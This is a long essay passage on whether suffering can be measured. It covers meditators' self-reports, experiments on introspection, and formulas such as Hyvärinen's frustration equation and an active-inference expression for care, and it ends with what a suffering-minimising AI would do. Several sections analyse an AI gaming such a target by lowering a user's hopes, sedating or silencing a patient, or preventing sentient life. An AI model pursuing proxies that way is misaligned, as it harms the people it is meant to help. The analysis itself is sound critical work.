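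Heartbeat tests make it harder for meditators to answer from what they have been taught. *Self-awareness, self-regulation, and self-transcendence (S-ART)* describes a 2008 study in which Sahib Khalsa's team compared non-meditators with Tibetan Buddhist and Kundalini yoga practitioners who had over 15 years of practice. Participants judged whether a series of tones coincided with their heartbeat, or with the pulse in their wrist. The meditators were no more accurate on either task. Their ratings of their own accuracy were slightly better calibrated, which is some evidence that they were better at knowing when they were guessing. In a later study covered in *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators*, Khalsa's team used a drug to make the heart beat harder, and again found no difference between 15 meditators and 15 other people.

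The heartbeat test may be at fault. Adams, Palmer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* that the usual version with tones is a poor test of both accuracy and insight. *From Self-Esteem to Selflessness* describes a training study that had people count their heartbeats instead. People who trained in mindfulness for nine months improved more than a control group, and those who improved most in the first three months also gained more emotional awareness overall.

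*The relationship between mindfulness and objective measures of body awareness* (Treves, Tello and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies with 879 participants. Mindfulness was associated with slightly greater accuracy on these measures, an effect of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect in the seven randomised trials was 0.20, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 58% of untrained people. The effect was not statistically significant for heartbeat tasks alone, or for comparisons of long-term meditators with other people. Treves and colleagues warn that a modest number of unpublished studies with null results could erase the overall finding.

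Few of these tests involve anything like suffering. The closest is a study summarised in *Domain-Specific Enhancement of Metacognitive Ability Following Meditation Training* (Baird, Mrazek and colleagues, 2014). Experienced meditators reported how they felt as they watched emotional films, and their reports followed their heart rate more closely than other people's did. Heart rate can rise with both delight and dread, so the study supports the meditators' reports of how stirred up they were more than their reports of how bad they felt.

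### Confidence and correction

Other researchers use tasks that don't involve the body and test whether people know when they are right. A participant answers a question, such as whether a word was on a list, and then says how sure they are. Researchers calculate how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, then divide this by how well the ratings could have separated them, given the person's score on the task. A result of 1 means the person's confidence used all the information behind their answers. Lower results mean some of that information was lost.

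Baird and colleagues randomly assigned 50 students to two weeks of classes in meditation or nutrition. The meditators' confidence became a better guide to whether they had remembered a word correctly, though their memory did not improve. Their confidence about a visual task did not become more accurate. The nutrition students did not improve on either task.

Schmidt, Reyes and colleagues (2019), in *Meditation focused on self-observation of the body impairs metacognitive efficiency*, did not replicate the improvement. They split a standard eight-week mindfulness course into two and randomly assigned 27 beginners to one half or the other. In the group that practised watching thoughts, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.15, which could easily be chance. In the group that practised attending to the body, it fell from 1.10 to 0.93. Yet both groups' scores rose by about the same amount on one of the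 two mindfulness questionnaires, so the body group described themselves as more aware while their confidence was becoming a worse guide to their performance.

The groups were small, and the weekly classes were less intensive than Baird's. Bryce, Neuenschwander and Eberhart say in *Mindfulness Experience and Metacognitive Monitoring in Young Meditation Practitioners* that only a few studies have examined the question with laboratory tasks, so more evidence could change the conclusion.

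A different kind of training has worked better. In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, 29 people practised a visual task for eight sessions and received feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Their calibration improved more than that of 32 people who did the same practice but were told only whether their answers were right, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not practised. This fits Schwitzgebel's diagnosis, because the training supplied the correction that introspection usually lacks. Meditation teachers also correct their students, but they can't see whether a student's mind contained aversion. They compare the student's description with what a good description should sound like, so a student could learn to produce that description without becoming more accurate.

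### When training changes the scale

Even an honest and observant meditator may use a rating scale differently after training. Researchers who study patients' quality of life call this response shift. People can change what they count as a 10, which feelings they think matter most, or what they understand the word they are rating to mean.

Suppose a man notices only half of his anxiety, so that his rating equals half its real strength. His anxiety is at 8, and he rates it 4. After a course he notices all of it, and by then it has fallen to 6:

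before: ½ × 8 = 4

after: 1 × 6 = 6

A man's anxiety can fall by a quarter while his rating of it rises by half. A rating can also fall when the feeling hasn't changed. After days of terror on a retreat, a woman may give a 3 to a headache she would once have rated a 5, though it hurts exactly as much.

A course can change how participants use a rating scale, and a randomised trial does not correct for this because the change occurs only in the group that takes the course. Researchers sometimes ask participants at the end to rate again how they felt at the start, so that they use the scale the same way for both ratings. But people remember past feelings poorly, and anyone who has spent eight weeks on a course has a reason to remember feeling worse before it than they did.

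Some evidence suggests that training changes the standards people use to judge their own experience. *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* notes that some mindfulness questionnaires do not distinguish experienced monks from novices, perhaps because the monks have a stricter idea of what it means to be attentive. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes experiments in which instruction changed what people took a feeling to mean. People usually take ease in reading something as a sign that it is familiar or true, but with training they came to take that ease as a sign that it was unfamiliar or false.

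Mylius, Guendelman and colleagues (2024), in *Meditation expertise influences response bias and prestimulus alpha activity*, compared how 31 expert meditators and 33 people who read regularly detected faint touches. Expertise affected response bias, which is how readily someone says "yes, I felt it" when unsure. The researchers could separate bias from sensitivity because they knew on which trials a touch had occurred. In the pain experiments, researchers know how hot the probe is but not how unpleasant it feels. If an expert rates the heat as less unpleasant than a novice does, researchers can't use the same method to tell whether the heat bothers the expert less or the expert has a different standard for calling something unpleasant.

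### Better ways of asking

Some researchers try to improve the questions people are asked about their experience. In micro-phenomenology, a method that the French researcher Claire Petitmengin helped develop, an interviewer helps the person relive one particular moment and asks how the experience unfolded, trying not to suggest an answer. If the person starts to generalise or explain, the interviewer brings them back to what happened.

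Petitmengin's team tested the method in 2013 by adapting an earlier psychology experiment. People chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then an experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. About a third of people noticed the swap without help, compared with 80% when an interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen. This is good evidence that careful questioning can improve reports, at least of a recent decision. But the interviews are slow and produce descriptions rather than numbers.

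Neurophenomenology, which the biologist Francisco Varela proposed in the 1990s, combines trained reports with brain recordings. In a 2002 experiment by Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues, four people practised a visual task until they could describe how ready they had felt just before each image appeared. When the researchers sorted the trials by these descriptions, the groups had different patterns of brain activity before the image, which averaging all the trials would have hidden. The reports were informative, but the recordings could not show that "ready" meant the same state in all four people.

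Later work has tried to give meditators a common vocabulary. In *Training novice practitioners to reliably report their meditation experience*, Abdoun, Zorn and colleagues (2019) taught beginners to describe their sessions along a set of shared dimensions. The beginners' reports were related to how much they had practised and not to a tendency to give answers that make a good impression. That removes one worry about such reports, but it leaves open whether the beginners learned to notice these dimensions in their experience or to describe their experience in those terms.

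### Moments and life stories

Another approach is to interrupt people at random and ask about the moment that has just passed, before they have time to turn it into a story. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, describes a pilot study that did this with advanced philosophy students in Mainz. He asked them to imagine an afterlife made up only of moments replayed from this life. For a week, they received ten messages a day on their phones at random times. After each one, they had to decide whether they would take the moment just before it into that afterlife.

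On average, the students chose 11.8 moments in the week, almost 31% of those they judged. Individual totals ranged from 0 to 36. In a second study, Metzinger left the afterlife out of the question and asked only whether they would like to relive the last moment. They said yes to a little over 28% of the moments.

The result surprised all the participants, and many began to argue with it. One said writing a dissertation added more value to life than momentary pleasures. Others said most of their moments were merely neutral, or that only the best experiences counted. Metzinger suspects they were explaining the result away. He speculates that evolution has given people an optimistic life story that keeps them going when the present is boring or unpleasant.

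He also says that the figures can't count as significant and that philosophy students are not representative. There are other reasons for caution. If 11.8 moments were 31% of the total, the average student judged about 38 moments, although the server sent 70 messages. The students may have missed more messages when absorbed in something enjoyable or asleep. A moment that is not worth reliving is also not necessarily one of suffering, since few people would want to repeat even a comfortable bus ride.

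The students' objections may be better than Metzinger allows. Someone who spends a dull afternoon checking footnotes can judge correctly that the afternoon is not worth repeating and that the dissertation is worth writing. These judgments are about different things, so accuracy doesn't settle which of them a value target should use. A system that relied on the sampled moments would judge most of these students' weeks unsatisfactory, whereas one that relied on the students' accounts of their lives would find much less to fix. Contemplatives tend to favour judgments of the moment, since they train people to watch experience as it arises, but teachers who tell a frightened student to stay on retreat are relying on a longer view of the student's life.

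### Whether meditation texts record experience

Much of what contemplatives are said to have discovered comes from old texts, not from living meditators. Robert Sharf, a scholar of Buddhism, argued in his 1995 essay *Buddhist Modernism and the Rhetoric of Meditative Experience* that readers misunderstand these texts when they treat them as reports of experience. Buddhaghosa's *Path of Purification*, the fifth-century manual behind much Theravāda teaching on the stages of insight, is largely an arrangement of scripture, and he does not claim to describe his own experience. On Sharf's reading, such works set out what a meditator *ought* to experience.

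Sharf adds that most monks in the past meditated little, and that the modern emphasis on personal experience owes a good deal to reformers of the last two centuries, some of whom had read Western philosophy and psychology. He also notes that living teachers use the same terms for states of absorption (jhāna) and stages of awakening but disagree about which experiences the terms refer to. Some deny that their rivals' students have reached the states they claim. If "jhāna" referred to an unmistakable experience, teachers should find it easier to agree.

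Janet Gyatso, a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism, replied in 1999 that Tibetan authors write at length about meditative experience and consider it important, so interest in it is not just a modern import. Autobiography is also a major genre in Tibet. Another reply is that instructions can be based on experience, just as a recipe is usually right about what should happen because somebody has made the dish. People can also disagree about how to label meditative states even if the states are real, just as doctors can disagree about the diagnosis of a patient who is certainly ill.

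These replies show that Sharf's argument does not make the texts worthless. But they don't justify treating the texts as a record of millennia of observations, because a reader usually can't tell which passages come from practice and which were written to complete a list. Sharf's argument also applies to laboratory research, because meditators whose reports match the doctrine have usually learned their vocabulary from these texts or from teachers who studied them.

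### Fear of death in Tibetan monasteries

Buddhist philosophers argue that people fear death because they believe in a lasting self, and that the fear should fade when they give up the belief. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested this with Tibetan monastics in India, lay Buddhists from Tibetan communities and Bhutan, Indian Hindus, and Christian and non-religious Americans.

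The monastics accepted the doctrine. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how connected they would be to their future selves at 6 on average, compared with 79 for the Americans. Almost all of them (95%) said they coped with the thought of death by remembering that no self stays the same.

The monastics were nevertheless the most afraid of losing the self. They averaged 5.74 on a seven-point scale of fear of self-annihilation, while the other groups averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. When the researchers asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer, the average was 2.23. On the full scale, which also covers fears such as punishment after death and harm to one's family, the monastics' fear of death was about the same as that of most other groups.

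The researchers also asked people to imagine a drug that they could take to live six months longer or give to a stranger who might gain more from it. Among the monastics, 72% said they would keep it even if the stranger would live more than five extra years. In the other groups, between 26% and 34% said the same.

None of the monastics were long-term meditators, so the study does not show that meditation fails to reduce the fear of death. Nichols and colleagues mention a traditional distinction between a belief in the self that argument can remove and an inborn one that only long meditation can remove. They suspect that the monastics had lost only the first. Alternatively, the monastics may have been more candid, or may have thought that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. People who have studied the self for years might also understand "destruction of the self" differently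 from an American taking an online survey.

The study does show that people can sincerely believe a doctrine, say it comforts them, and still report the fear it is supposed to remove. An interviewer who asked only how they coped would have got the impression that the doctrine had removed the fear. Advanced meditators who say they no longer suffer may well be right, but their sincerity and knowledge of the teaching are not enough to establish it.

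### Comparing people, animals and infants

Even if training made everyone an accurate observer of their own feelings, one person's ratings would still not be comparable with another's. Fox's team told each participant to give a 9 to whatever was most intense *for them* and a 1 to whatever was least. This suited their purposes, but it means that a novice's 9 might be less intense than an expert's 4. Ordinary pain scales have the same problem in a less obvious form. If 10 is the worst pain a person can imagine, a woman who has been through a difficult labour may mean more pain by a 10 than a man who has never had worse than a sprained ankle.

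The psychologist Linda Bartoshuk has reduced the problem by asking people to compare sensations of different kinds. Someone might say that a pain is as strong as a certain sound is loud. If two groups hear equally well, a pain that one group matches to a louder sound is probably stronger. This works for the averages of large groups, but it can't show whether Ana's pain is worse than Ben's, because Ana may hear the same sound as louder than Ben does. There is also no obvious sound to match with aversion or the dread of losing oneself.

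Newborns and animals give no reports to correct. Until the late 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they doubted that babies felt pain as adults do. In a 1987 trial, Kanwaljeet Anand's team found that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had much smaller stress responses and fewer complications. Doctors now score babies' pain from their faces, cries and heart rates. When researchers let chickens choose their food, lame birds ate more of the feed containing a painkiller than healthy birds did, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate.

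This is good evidence that the chickens were in pain and that the drug relieved it. It may also be evidence about aversion, since a bird that seeks out a painkiller is acting to make something stop. But contemplatives learned to separate pain from aversion by training people and listening to their reports. Nobody can teach a chicken to rate the two separately, so we can't find out how much of its suffering is the pain in its leg and how much, if any, is the "second dart" of aversion. We also can't convert the amount of drugged feed it eats into points on a human scale.

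Language models can describe distress fluently and rate it from 0 to 10, but they learned to do so from people's descriptions of their own distress. They would probably produce such descriptions whether or not they felt anything.

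## Formulas that put suffering in computational terms

Some researchers have tried to find a way to work out suffering without asking the sufferer, which would be useful because chickens cannot rate their suffering and language models produce ratings that may mean nothing. They describe suffering as something that happens in any system that pursues goals or learns from its mistakes, and that a designer could in principle calculate from how the system works. But most of the difficulty lies in the inputs these formulas need.

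### Stress as a gap

The simplest definition comes from Doctor and colleagues, who start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep themselves near a preferred condition. They use "stress" for the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state, and they offer the word as a translation of *duḥkha*. As a formula:

stress = distance between current state and optimal state

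If a room is at 17°C and the thermostat is set to 20°C, the stress is the 3-degree gap, which drives the system to act until the gap closes. Doctor and colleagues define care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the capacity to identify stress and seek relief from it.

The definition applies to creatures of any size. Bacteria try to manage the sugar around them. A dog probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, but people worry about what will happen after they die. A tissue can be far from its proper shape even when every cell in it has enough sugar, so stress can exist at one level of a body and not at another.

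Calculating stress requires knowing the optimal state, which Doctor and colleagues say depends on context and changes over time. During a fever, for example, the body raises its own target temperature. A patient at 38°C whose body is aiming for 39.5°C shivers and feels cold. The patient is 1.5 degrees below that target and 1 degree above the healthy one, and the definition doesn't specify which gap is the stress. The paper also alternates between "optimal", "desired" and "life-optimal" conditions. These coincide for a thirsty person who wants water, but not for a smoker who wants a cigarette. The distance from the optimal state also needs a definition. To calculate the total stress of someone who is two degrees too cold and an hour late for dinner, somebody has to decide how many degrees are equivalent to an hour.

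The gap matches the restless striving in Buddhist accounts of dukkha, but it is a poor measure of suffering in people who strive calmly. Someone who takes the Bodhisattva vow adopts the welfare of all beings as a goal, which makes the gap practically infinite. Yet Doctor and colleagues say the vow allows a person to keep growing without disappointment or fear, because the person gladly accepts a task that never ends. If they are right, someone with an enormous gap may suffer very little.

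### The frustration equation

Hyvärinen, of the University of Helsinki, uses expectations where Doctor's team uses optimal states. A program that learns from rewards also learns to predict them. When a reward falls short of the prediction, the program uses the error to predict better next time. Hyvärinen calls this shortfall "reward loss". He thinks frustration consists largely of such losses and is the main cause of suffering. Fear fits the same scheme, since his *Summary of "Painful Intelligence"* (2024) defines a threat as the prediction of a large and fairly probable frustration.

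The same loss can bother one person more than another. In *Overview of the causes and mechanisms*, a chapter from the first edition of his book, Hyvärinen therefore multiplies it by three other factors:

frustration = perceived (expected reward − obtained reward) × certainty × attention × number of times perceived

If the reward is better than expected, frustration is zero. The formula includes the last factor because people replay disappointments in their heads, and each replay repeats the loss.

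Suppose Maya expects a pay rise worth 10 to her and gets one worth 4. She is fairly certain that she has understood the letter announcing it (0.8) and gives the matter half her attention (0.5). She goes through it ten times, including her first reading. Her frustration is 6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 24. An assistant told to halve that number could do so in several ways.

| What changes | Calculation | Frustration |
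|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10 − 4) × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 | 24 |
| The employer offers 7 | (10 − 7) × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 | 12 |
| Maya expects only 7 | (7 − 4) × 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 | 12 |
| Distractions halve her attention | (10 − 4) × 0.8 × 0.25 × 10 | 12 |
| She becomes unsure what the letter means | (10 − 4) × 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 | 12 |
| She goes through it only five times | (10 − 4) × 0.8 × 0.5 × 5 | 12 |

Only the better offer gives Maya more money. The score is the same whether the assistant helps her negotiate, lowers her hopes or confuses her about the letter.

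Over several years, lowering Maya's hopes may even score better. Hyvärinen points out that an agent that gets more reward comes to expect more, so it is never satisfied. If Maya gets 7 this year, she may expect 10 again next year, and another offer of 4 would bring her score back to 24. If she has learned to expect 7, the same offer would give a score of 12.

Hyvärinen wrote the equation for people who want to suffer less, not as a target for machines, and he doesn't claim that it could necessarily quantify anyone's suffering. The first remedy he draws from it is to lower expectations, as a Stoic might. That is sensible advice for Maya if her employer won't raise her pay and she chooses to follow it, but it would be much less sensible for an assistant to lower her expectations because that is easier than getting her a rise.

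### What the factors leave open

Applying the equation requires first deciding what counts as reward. Hyvärinen says that human rewards come mainly from evolution, which can make people crave things that are neither good for them nor pleasant. Someone who misses out on a fourth doughnut has a reward loss but may be better off.

Expectations cause more trouble. A man whose back has hurt equally badly for years expects a reward of −6 tomorrow and gets −6, so his frustration is zero. The equation is about mental pain and needn't cover the sensation in his back, but his misery about it is surely mental. In *Summarizing the mechanisms of suffering*, a chapter from the second edition, Hyvärinen suggests that people can be frustrated by not getting what they want as well as by not getting what they expect, and that someone pursuing a goal is in a sense "expecting" to reach it. If the man's goal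 is a painless back, his frustration is 6 every day. That seems the better answer, but the expected reward in the equation can now be either what he predicts (−6) or what he wants (0), and his frustration is zero in the first case and 6 in the second.

The factor for certainty comes from how learning programs handle noisy data. A program that fits a line to measurements gives each error a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise, so doubling the variance halves the weight. The program should therefore learn less from an uncertain loss, and Hyvärinen infers that such a loss should also hurt less. The inference is reasonable for pay rises. But by this formula, a patient who is half sure of bad news would be half as frustrated as one who is certain, and many people find waiting for a biopsy result worse than knowing it.

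"Attention" covers both how much a person notices the loss and how seriously the person takes whatever is in their consciousness. Hyvärinen puts both in the same factor for simplicity. A patient watching television notices her pain less, while an expert practising open monitoring notices it fully but treats it as a passing event. A measure that combined both kinds of attention would not distinguish distraction from equanimity, a difference contemplatives spend years teaching.

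The equation also lacks a rule for combining losses on different time scales. Hyvärinen would apply it separately to each scale, from milliseconds to years. In his example, someone fetching orange juice pulls harder and barely notices if the fridge door sticks at the first pull, but it hurts if the door is broken, because the whole plan has failed.

### Craving when nothing is lost

Ruth, who spent the end of a pleasant dinner wishing it would last, is a harder case for Hyvärinen. She expected a good evening and had one, so her reward loss during dinner is zero, but many Buddhists would say her craving was already a form of suffering.

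Hyvärinen is tempted to agree, and *Summarizing the mechanisms of suffering* offers two possible explanations. Wanting something might always involve predicting that one may not get it, which would make every desire a small threat. Or picturing a goal that differs from the present state might itself set off an error signal, an idea close to the stress gap of Doctor and colleagues. He leaves the question to future research, and at the end of the book he says it is not quite clear how suffering from desire itself fits his framework. He also doubts that frustration covers some social emotions or the feeling that life has no meaning.

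This is a serious gap in a theory that takes so much from Buddhism. In the Buddha's first discourse, craving is the origin of dukkha, but a system that used the frustration equation would detect nothing wrong with Ruth's evening until it was over.

### A program with constant "pain"

More recent work puts such quantities into programs that actually run. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, trained programs to find food on a grid of 49 squares. Each program learned from a score that the researchers call well-being:

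well-being = happiness − weight × belief that it is in pain

The program's happiness combines up to three things: whether it has found food, how the result compares with the expected result, and how the result compares with a fixed standard. When happiness drops below zero, the program registers a "noxious" signal. It uses the history of these signals to estimate the probability that it is in pain.

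Petrowski and Gašić compared a normal version of the program with a "chronic pain" version, while acknowledging that neither represents clinical pain. The normal version assumes that noxious signals occur 80% of the time when it is in pain and 10% of the time when it isn't, so its belief that it is in pain changes with the signals. The chronic version assumes a rate of 60% in both states. The signals therefore provide no information about its state, and its belief stays at about 78% whatever happens. In effect, it receives a fixed penalty at every step.

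In one test, the food moved to another corner after every 1,250 steps of a 5,000-step run. Among programs whose rewards depended on food and expectations, the best chronic-pain program averaged 4,215 steps at the food, compared with 3,814 for the best normal one. Yet its total well-being was negative throughout its life, while the normal program's stayed positive. Its momentary well-being rose to about zero only when it reached the food, which the researchers compare to the relief an addict gets from a drug. The penalty probably helps because it makes familiar squares look worse than untried ones, so the program starts exploring sooner. These were the best performers in a search through about 312,000 reward functions, and chronic-pain programs were also among the worst performers.

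A negative total for lifetime well-being doesn't mean that a successful program had a bad life. The researchers chose the weight on pain because it helped the program find food, and with a small enough weight, the total would have been positive.

### Four conditions for suffering

Metzinger, whose students judged which moments they would relive, begins with experience instead of error. He proposes four conditions that anything must meet in order to suffer:

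- **Consciousness.** There must be some experience. A person in dreamless sleep doesn't suffer.
- **A self-model.** The system must have an inner picture of itself that makes the experience feel like its own. This doesn't require language or abstract thought.
- **Negative valence.** The experience must go against the system's preferences, so that the system wants it to end.
- **Transparency.** The system must be unable to experience the state as a mere representation. An ordinary nightmare is transparent, whereas someone in a lucid dream knows that the monster is only a dream.

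Metzinger calls these conditions necessary for suffering but doesn't claim they are sufficient, so they can rule suffering out but can't show that it is present. Because nobody knows whether the list is complete, he recommends giving moral consideration to anything that meets all four.

Measuring suffering requires a unit as well as a list of conditions, and Metzinger calls finding the right unit the "metric problem". His candidate is the "negative self-model moment", a single moment of experience that meets the conditions. The aim would be to minimise how often such moments occur.

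A simple count would ignore how bad each moment is. Ten seconds of being on fire and ten seconds of faint boredom would score the same if all moments were equally long. Metzinger thinks that most human suffering is of the faint kind, so boredom and vague worry could outweigh agony in the total. He also suspects that people often call such moments neutral because they have given up trying to change them. If he is right, a count based on people's reports would miss some suffering. Nobody can count a robot's moments of suffering at all, because there is no reliable test for consciousness.

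If the conditions are necessary, removing any one of them would end suffering. Metzinger connects some of these ways of ending suffering with old contemplative aims. Buddhist philosophers have explored the loss of the sense of self for 25 centuries, and the ideal of equanimity resembles a life without preferences.

### Machines that learn without suffering

In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, Agarwal and Edelman use Metzinger's conditions to look for a way to design a conscious machine that learns well and doesn't suffer. They reject removing the self-model, because the machine must understand itself as a thing in the world, and they reject removing valence, because the machine must prefer success to failure. They also expect a machine without transparency to work badly, since it would be constantly aware of its own information processing.

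Agarwal and Edelman instead suggest training a machine, partly through something like meditation, to identify with a bare awareness. Advanced meditators describe this awareness as having no content of its own and lying behind all other experiences. The machine would still register failures and learn from them, but it would not experience them as happening to itself.

Their other main proposal uses a common design in reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. A machine that identified only with the actor would experience a bad score as something inflicted on it. If its self-model included the critic, they think, the machine would see where the bad feeling came from and could watch the feeling fade as its performance improved. They accept that this would not help a machine that could not reach its goals.

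Hyvärinen makes a related distinction between two imaginary drugs. One weakens a person's error signals, so the person suffers less but learns more slowly. The other leaves the signals intact but keeps them out of consciousness. Agarwal and Edelman want something like the second drug for machines, although they accept that nobody yet knows whether their methods would work.

If the methods did work, it would be hard to tell. A machine that didn't suffer would have the same goals, rewards and errors as one that did, so its stress gap and reward loss would be the same too. The two machines would differ in what they took themselves to be. We could ask the machine about this, but its designers would have trained it to give the reassuring answer.

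### A formula for boundless care

Laukkonen and colleagues offer the most technical expression, for a system that would act on other beings' suffering. It comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce a quantity called free energy. Roughly, free energy is low when the agent's beliefs explain what it observes and the observations are what it expected. Their version for boundless care is:

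F = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / ( p(o ∣ s, w, γ) p(s, w ∣ u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | Free energy, the quantity the AI minimises |
| o | What the AI observes |
| s | The AI's own states |
| w | Others' well-being |
| u | Policies, or courses of action the AI could take |
| q(s, w, u) | The AI's current beliefs about all three, as probabilities |
| p(o ∣ s, w, γ) | How probable the observations would be, given those states and that well-being |
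| γ | Precision, or how much weight the AI gives to signs of others' distress |
| p(s, w ∣ u) | The states and well-being the AI expects from each policy |
| p(u) | How probable the AI considers each policy in advance |
| ln | The natural logarithm |
| ∫ … ds dw du | Adding up over every possible combination of s, w and u |

In a simplified example that leaves out the AI's own states and policies, an AI listens outside the hospital room of a patient who is either well or unwell. Unwell patients groan 90% of the time and well patients 10%. The designers have built in a 90% expectation that the patient is well. If the AI draws the best possible conclusion from what it hears, its free energy is −ln p(o), where o is what it hears. The less the AI expected o, the higher its free energy.

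groan: p = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so F = 1.71

silence: p = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so F = 0.20

An AI that acts to lower its free energy therefore has a reason to stop hearing the patient groan. It could achieve this by treating the patient, but also by sedating them or blocking the sound with a thicker door.

If the designers instead build in a 90% expectation that the patient is *unwell*, the two results swap, and the AI has a reason to keep the patient groaning. The kindness in the first version came entirely from the expectation the designers chose, so the same formula would work equally well in a cruel system. Raising γ makes the AI more sensitive to signs of distress, but that sensitivity would also help a system designed to cause suffering.

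The formula takes others' well-being, w, as given, though a value target has to define it. The formula doesn't specify whether w means freedom from pain, freedom from craving or getting what one wants, how to combine a patient's well-being with a nurse's, or whether a chicken has any. Laukkonen and colleagues say that suffering is sometimes natural and necessary for a longer-term goal, as when raising a child. A designer would have to build that judgment into w or into the AI's expectations.

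Laukkonen and colleagues present the mathematics as an illustration, and their experiment used written prompts instead. The paper has similar expressions for its other principles, and the one for emptiness may conflict with care. It raises the AI's prior expectations to a power α, and a low α makes the AI hold its beliefs and goals lightly. But in the hospital example, the AI's care is a prior expectation. If α applied to it too and fell to zero, groans and silence would give the same free energy, and the AI would have no reason to prefer either. Laukkonen and colleagues know that wisdom without compassion can be cold, but they don't explain how the combined mathematics would protect the AI's care.

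### A thermostat, an adept and a program

The table applies each formula to the thermostat in the cold room, the adept with a kidney stone and the food-finding program. The researchers did not discuss these exact cases, so most entries extend what they wrote.

| Formula | Thermostat | Adept in pain | Learning program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress gap | Stressed by 3 degrees | The body is stressed, but perhaps not the person | Stressed when its reward is negative |
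| Frustration equation | No frustration, because it predicts no reward | Little or none, if "attention" includes taking the pain seriously | Frustrated when reward falls short, once someone defines its certainty and attention |
| Metzinger's conditions | Does not suffer unless it is conscious | Does not suffer if there is no wish for the pain to end | Does not suffer unless it is conscious |
| Care expression | Depends on whether w includes it | Depends on what w means | Depends on whether w includes it |

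The quantities that are easiest to calculate apply to things few people think can suffer. Doctor and colleagues liken stress to negative reward and to the loss function, which measures how far a program's output is from the right answer. By that comparison, a program that is bad at recognising cats is under stress, and training reduces its stress. Under Hyvärinen's definitions, any advanced AI could be said to suffer, but he thinks computers are most likely not conscious and so can't suffer as people do. That restriction is sensible, but the equation has no factor for consciousness, so a designer would have to add one without knowing how to measure consciousness.

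When applied to an adept, the formulas that look closest to contemplative teaching depend on facts that only the adept can report, such as how seriously they take the pain or whether they want it to stop. A single score also can't separate the two darts, physical pain and the distress added to it. If an adept with a kidney stone scores zero, the score reflects their lack of distress but leaves out the stone, which still needs a doctor.

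The sizes of the scores mean even less across different kinds of system. If Petrowski and Gašić had multiplied every term in their program's well-being score by 1,000, the program could have made the same moves, because only the relative sizes of the rewards affect its choices. But its reward losses would have been 1,000 times as large. A designer who added those losses to Maya's 24 would have to choose between the original and multiplied scores, and the program's behaviour would give no reason to prefer either.

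## What a system would do if it minimised suffering

Suppose designers had decided that people suffer when an experience feels bad and they want it to stop, and had found a scale with a true zero and units that add up across people. They could then tell a capable AI system to minimise total suffering. The system would look for the easiest ways to lower the total, and solving people's problems is often difficult.

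### Cheap ways to lower the total

Goodhart's law implies that a pain rating becomes a worse guide to pain the harder a system works to lower it. If a hospital tries ten treatments and keeps the one with the lowest pain ratings, it has probably found a good painkiller. But a system that can try ten million things, including ways of talking to patients, may well find one that stops patients complaining without reducing their pain.

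Buddhists undertake not to lie, so they could not approve of a system that tricked people into giving better ratings. But they also teach that untrained people misjudge their own experience, and a system could use this as a reason to ignore what people say. In one discourse, the Buddha compares people who chase sense pleasures to a leper who burns his sores over hot coals and mistakes the pain for pleasure. In *Is Buddhism without rebirth ‘nihilism with a happy face’?*, Baker balances this against another discourse, in which the Buddha tells ordinary people to give up things "when you know for yourselves" that they are unwholesome. That advice would be pointless if their judgment could not be trusted at all.

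A perfect measure of suffering would prevent this kind of cheating, but a system could still lower the true total in ways nobody wanted.

The system could sedate people, since an unconscious person feels nothing bad and doesn't want anything to stop. Anyone who valued cessation only as an absence of experience would have no objection, but most Buddhists would object to permanent sedation because they hold that people must come to understand dukkha. Gethin's *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?* describes early commentators who saw dying as an opportunity for insight and advised sick monks to stay mindful.

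Lowering people's hopes has more contemplative support. The Stoics recommended it, as Hyvärinen does, and on Baker's reading of Buddhism, well-being depends mainly on how people respond to what they get. A system that learned only this from Buddhism would rarely try to improve anyone's circumstances. But compassionate Buddhists do try, for example in the Engaged Buddhism movement, whose members campaign against the social and economic causes of suffering and have worked on hunger in Sri Lanka and care for the elderly.

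The system could also retrain everyone's mind. Baker explains why traditional Buddhists might see this as the only real help. In their view, even the happiest person in the world would die, be reborn and face dukkha again, so help that leaves craving in place brings only temporary relief. Baker also argues that Buddhists should in principle support altering the brain to end suffering, if it has no harmful side effects, because they don't believe in a sacred human essence.

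A story in the Buddhist monastic code shows why that proviso matters. In Dhamma.gift's translation, *Vinaya Piṭaka*, the Buddha praises meditation on the unattractiveness of the body and then goes on retreat for two weeks. The monks practise it so intensely that they come to loathe their bodies, and many kill themselves or ask others to kill them. When the Buddha returns, he asks why there are so few monks and teaches the rest to meditate on the breath instead. *The Mass Suicide of Monks in Discourse and Vinaya Literature* discusses the story in six surviving monastic codes. Whether or not it happened, early Buddhists evidently believed that a practice the Buddha recommended could be disastrous without supervision. The story is more a reason for caution than an argument against compulsion. A better argument against compulsion is that the Buddha asked people to see the end of dukkha for themselves.

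The most thorough method is to prevent sentient life, because beings that don't exist can't suffer.

### The argument for an empty world

If sᵢ is the suffering of individual i, the system minimises

S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

No term in the sum S can be negative, so S can't fall below zero. An empty world scores zero, and a single headache makes an inhabited world score worse. Minimising the average instead doesn't solve the problem. If three people suffer at levels 2, 2 and 8, the average is 4, and removing the person who suffers most lowers it to 2.

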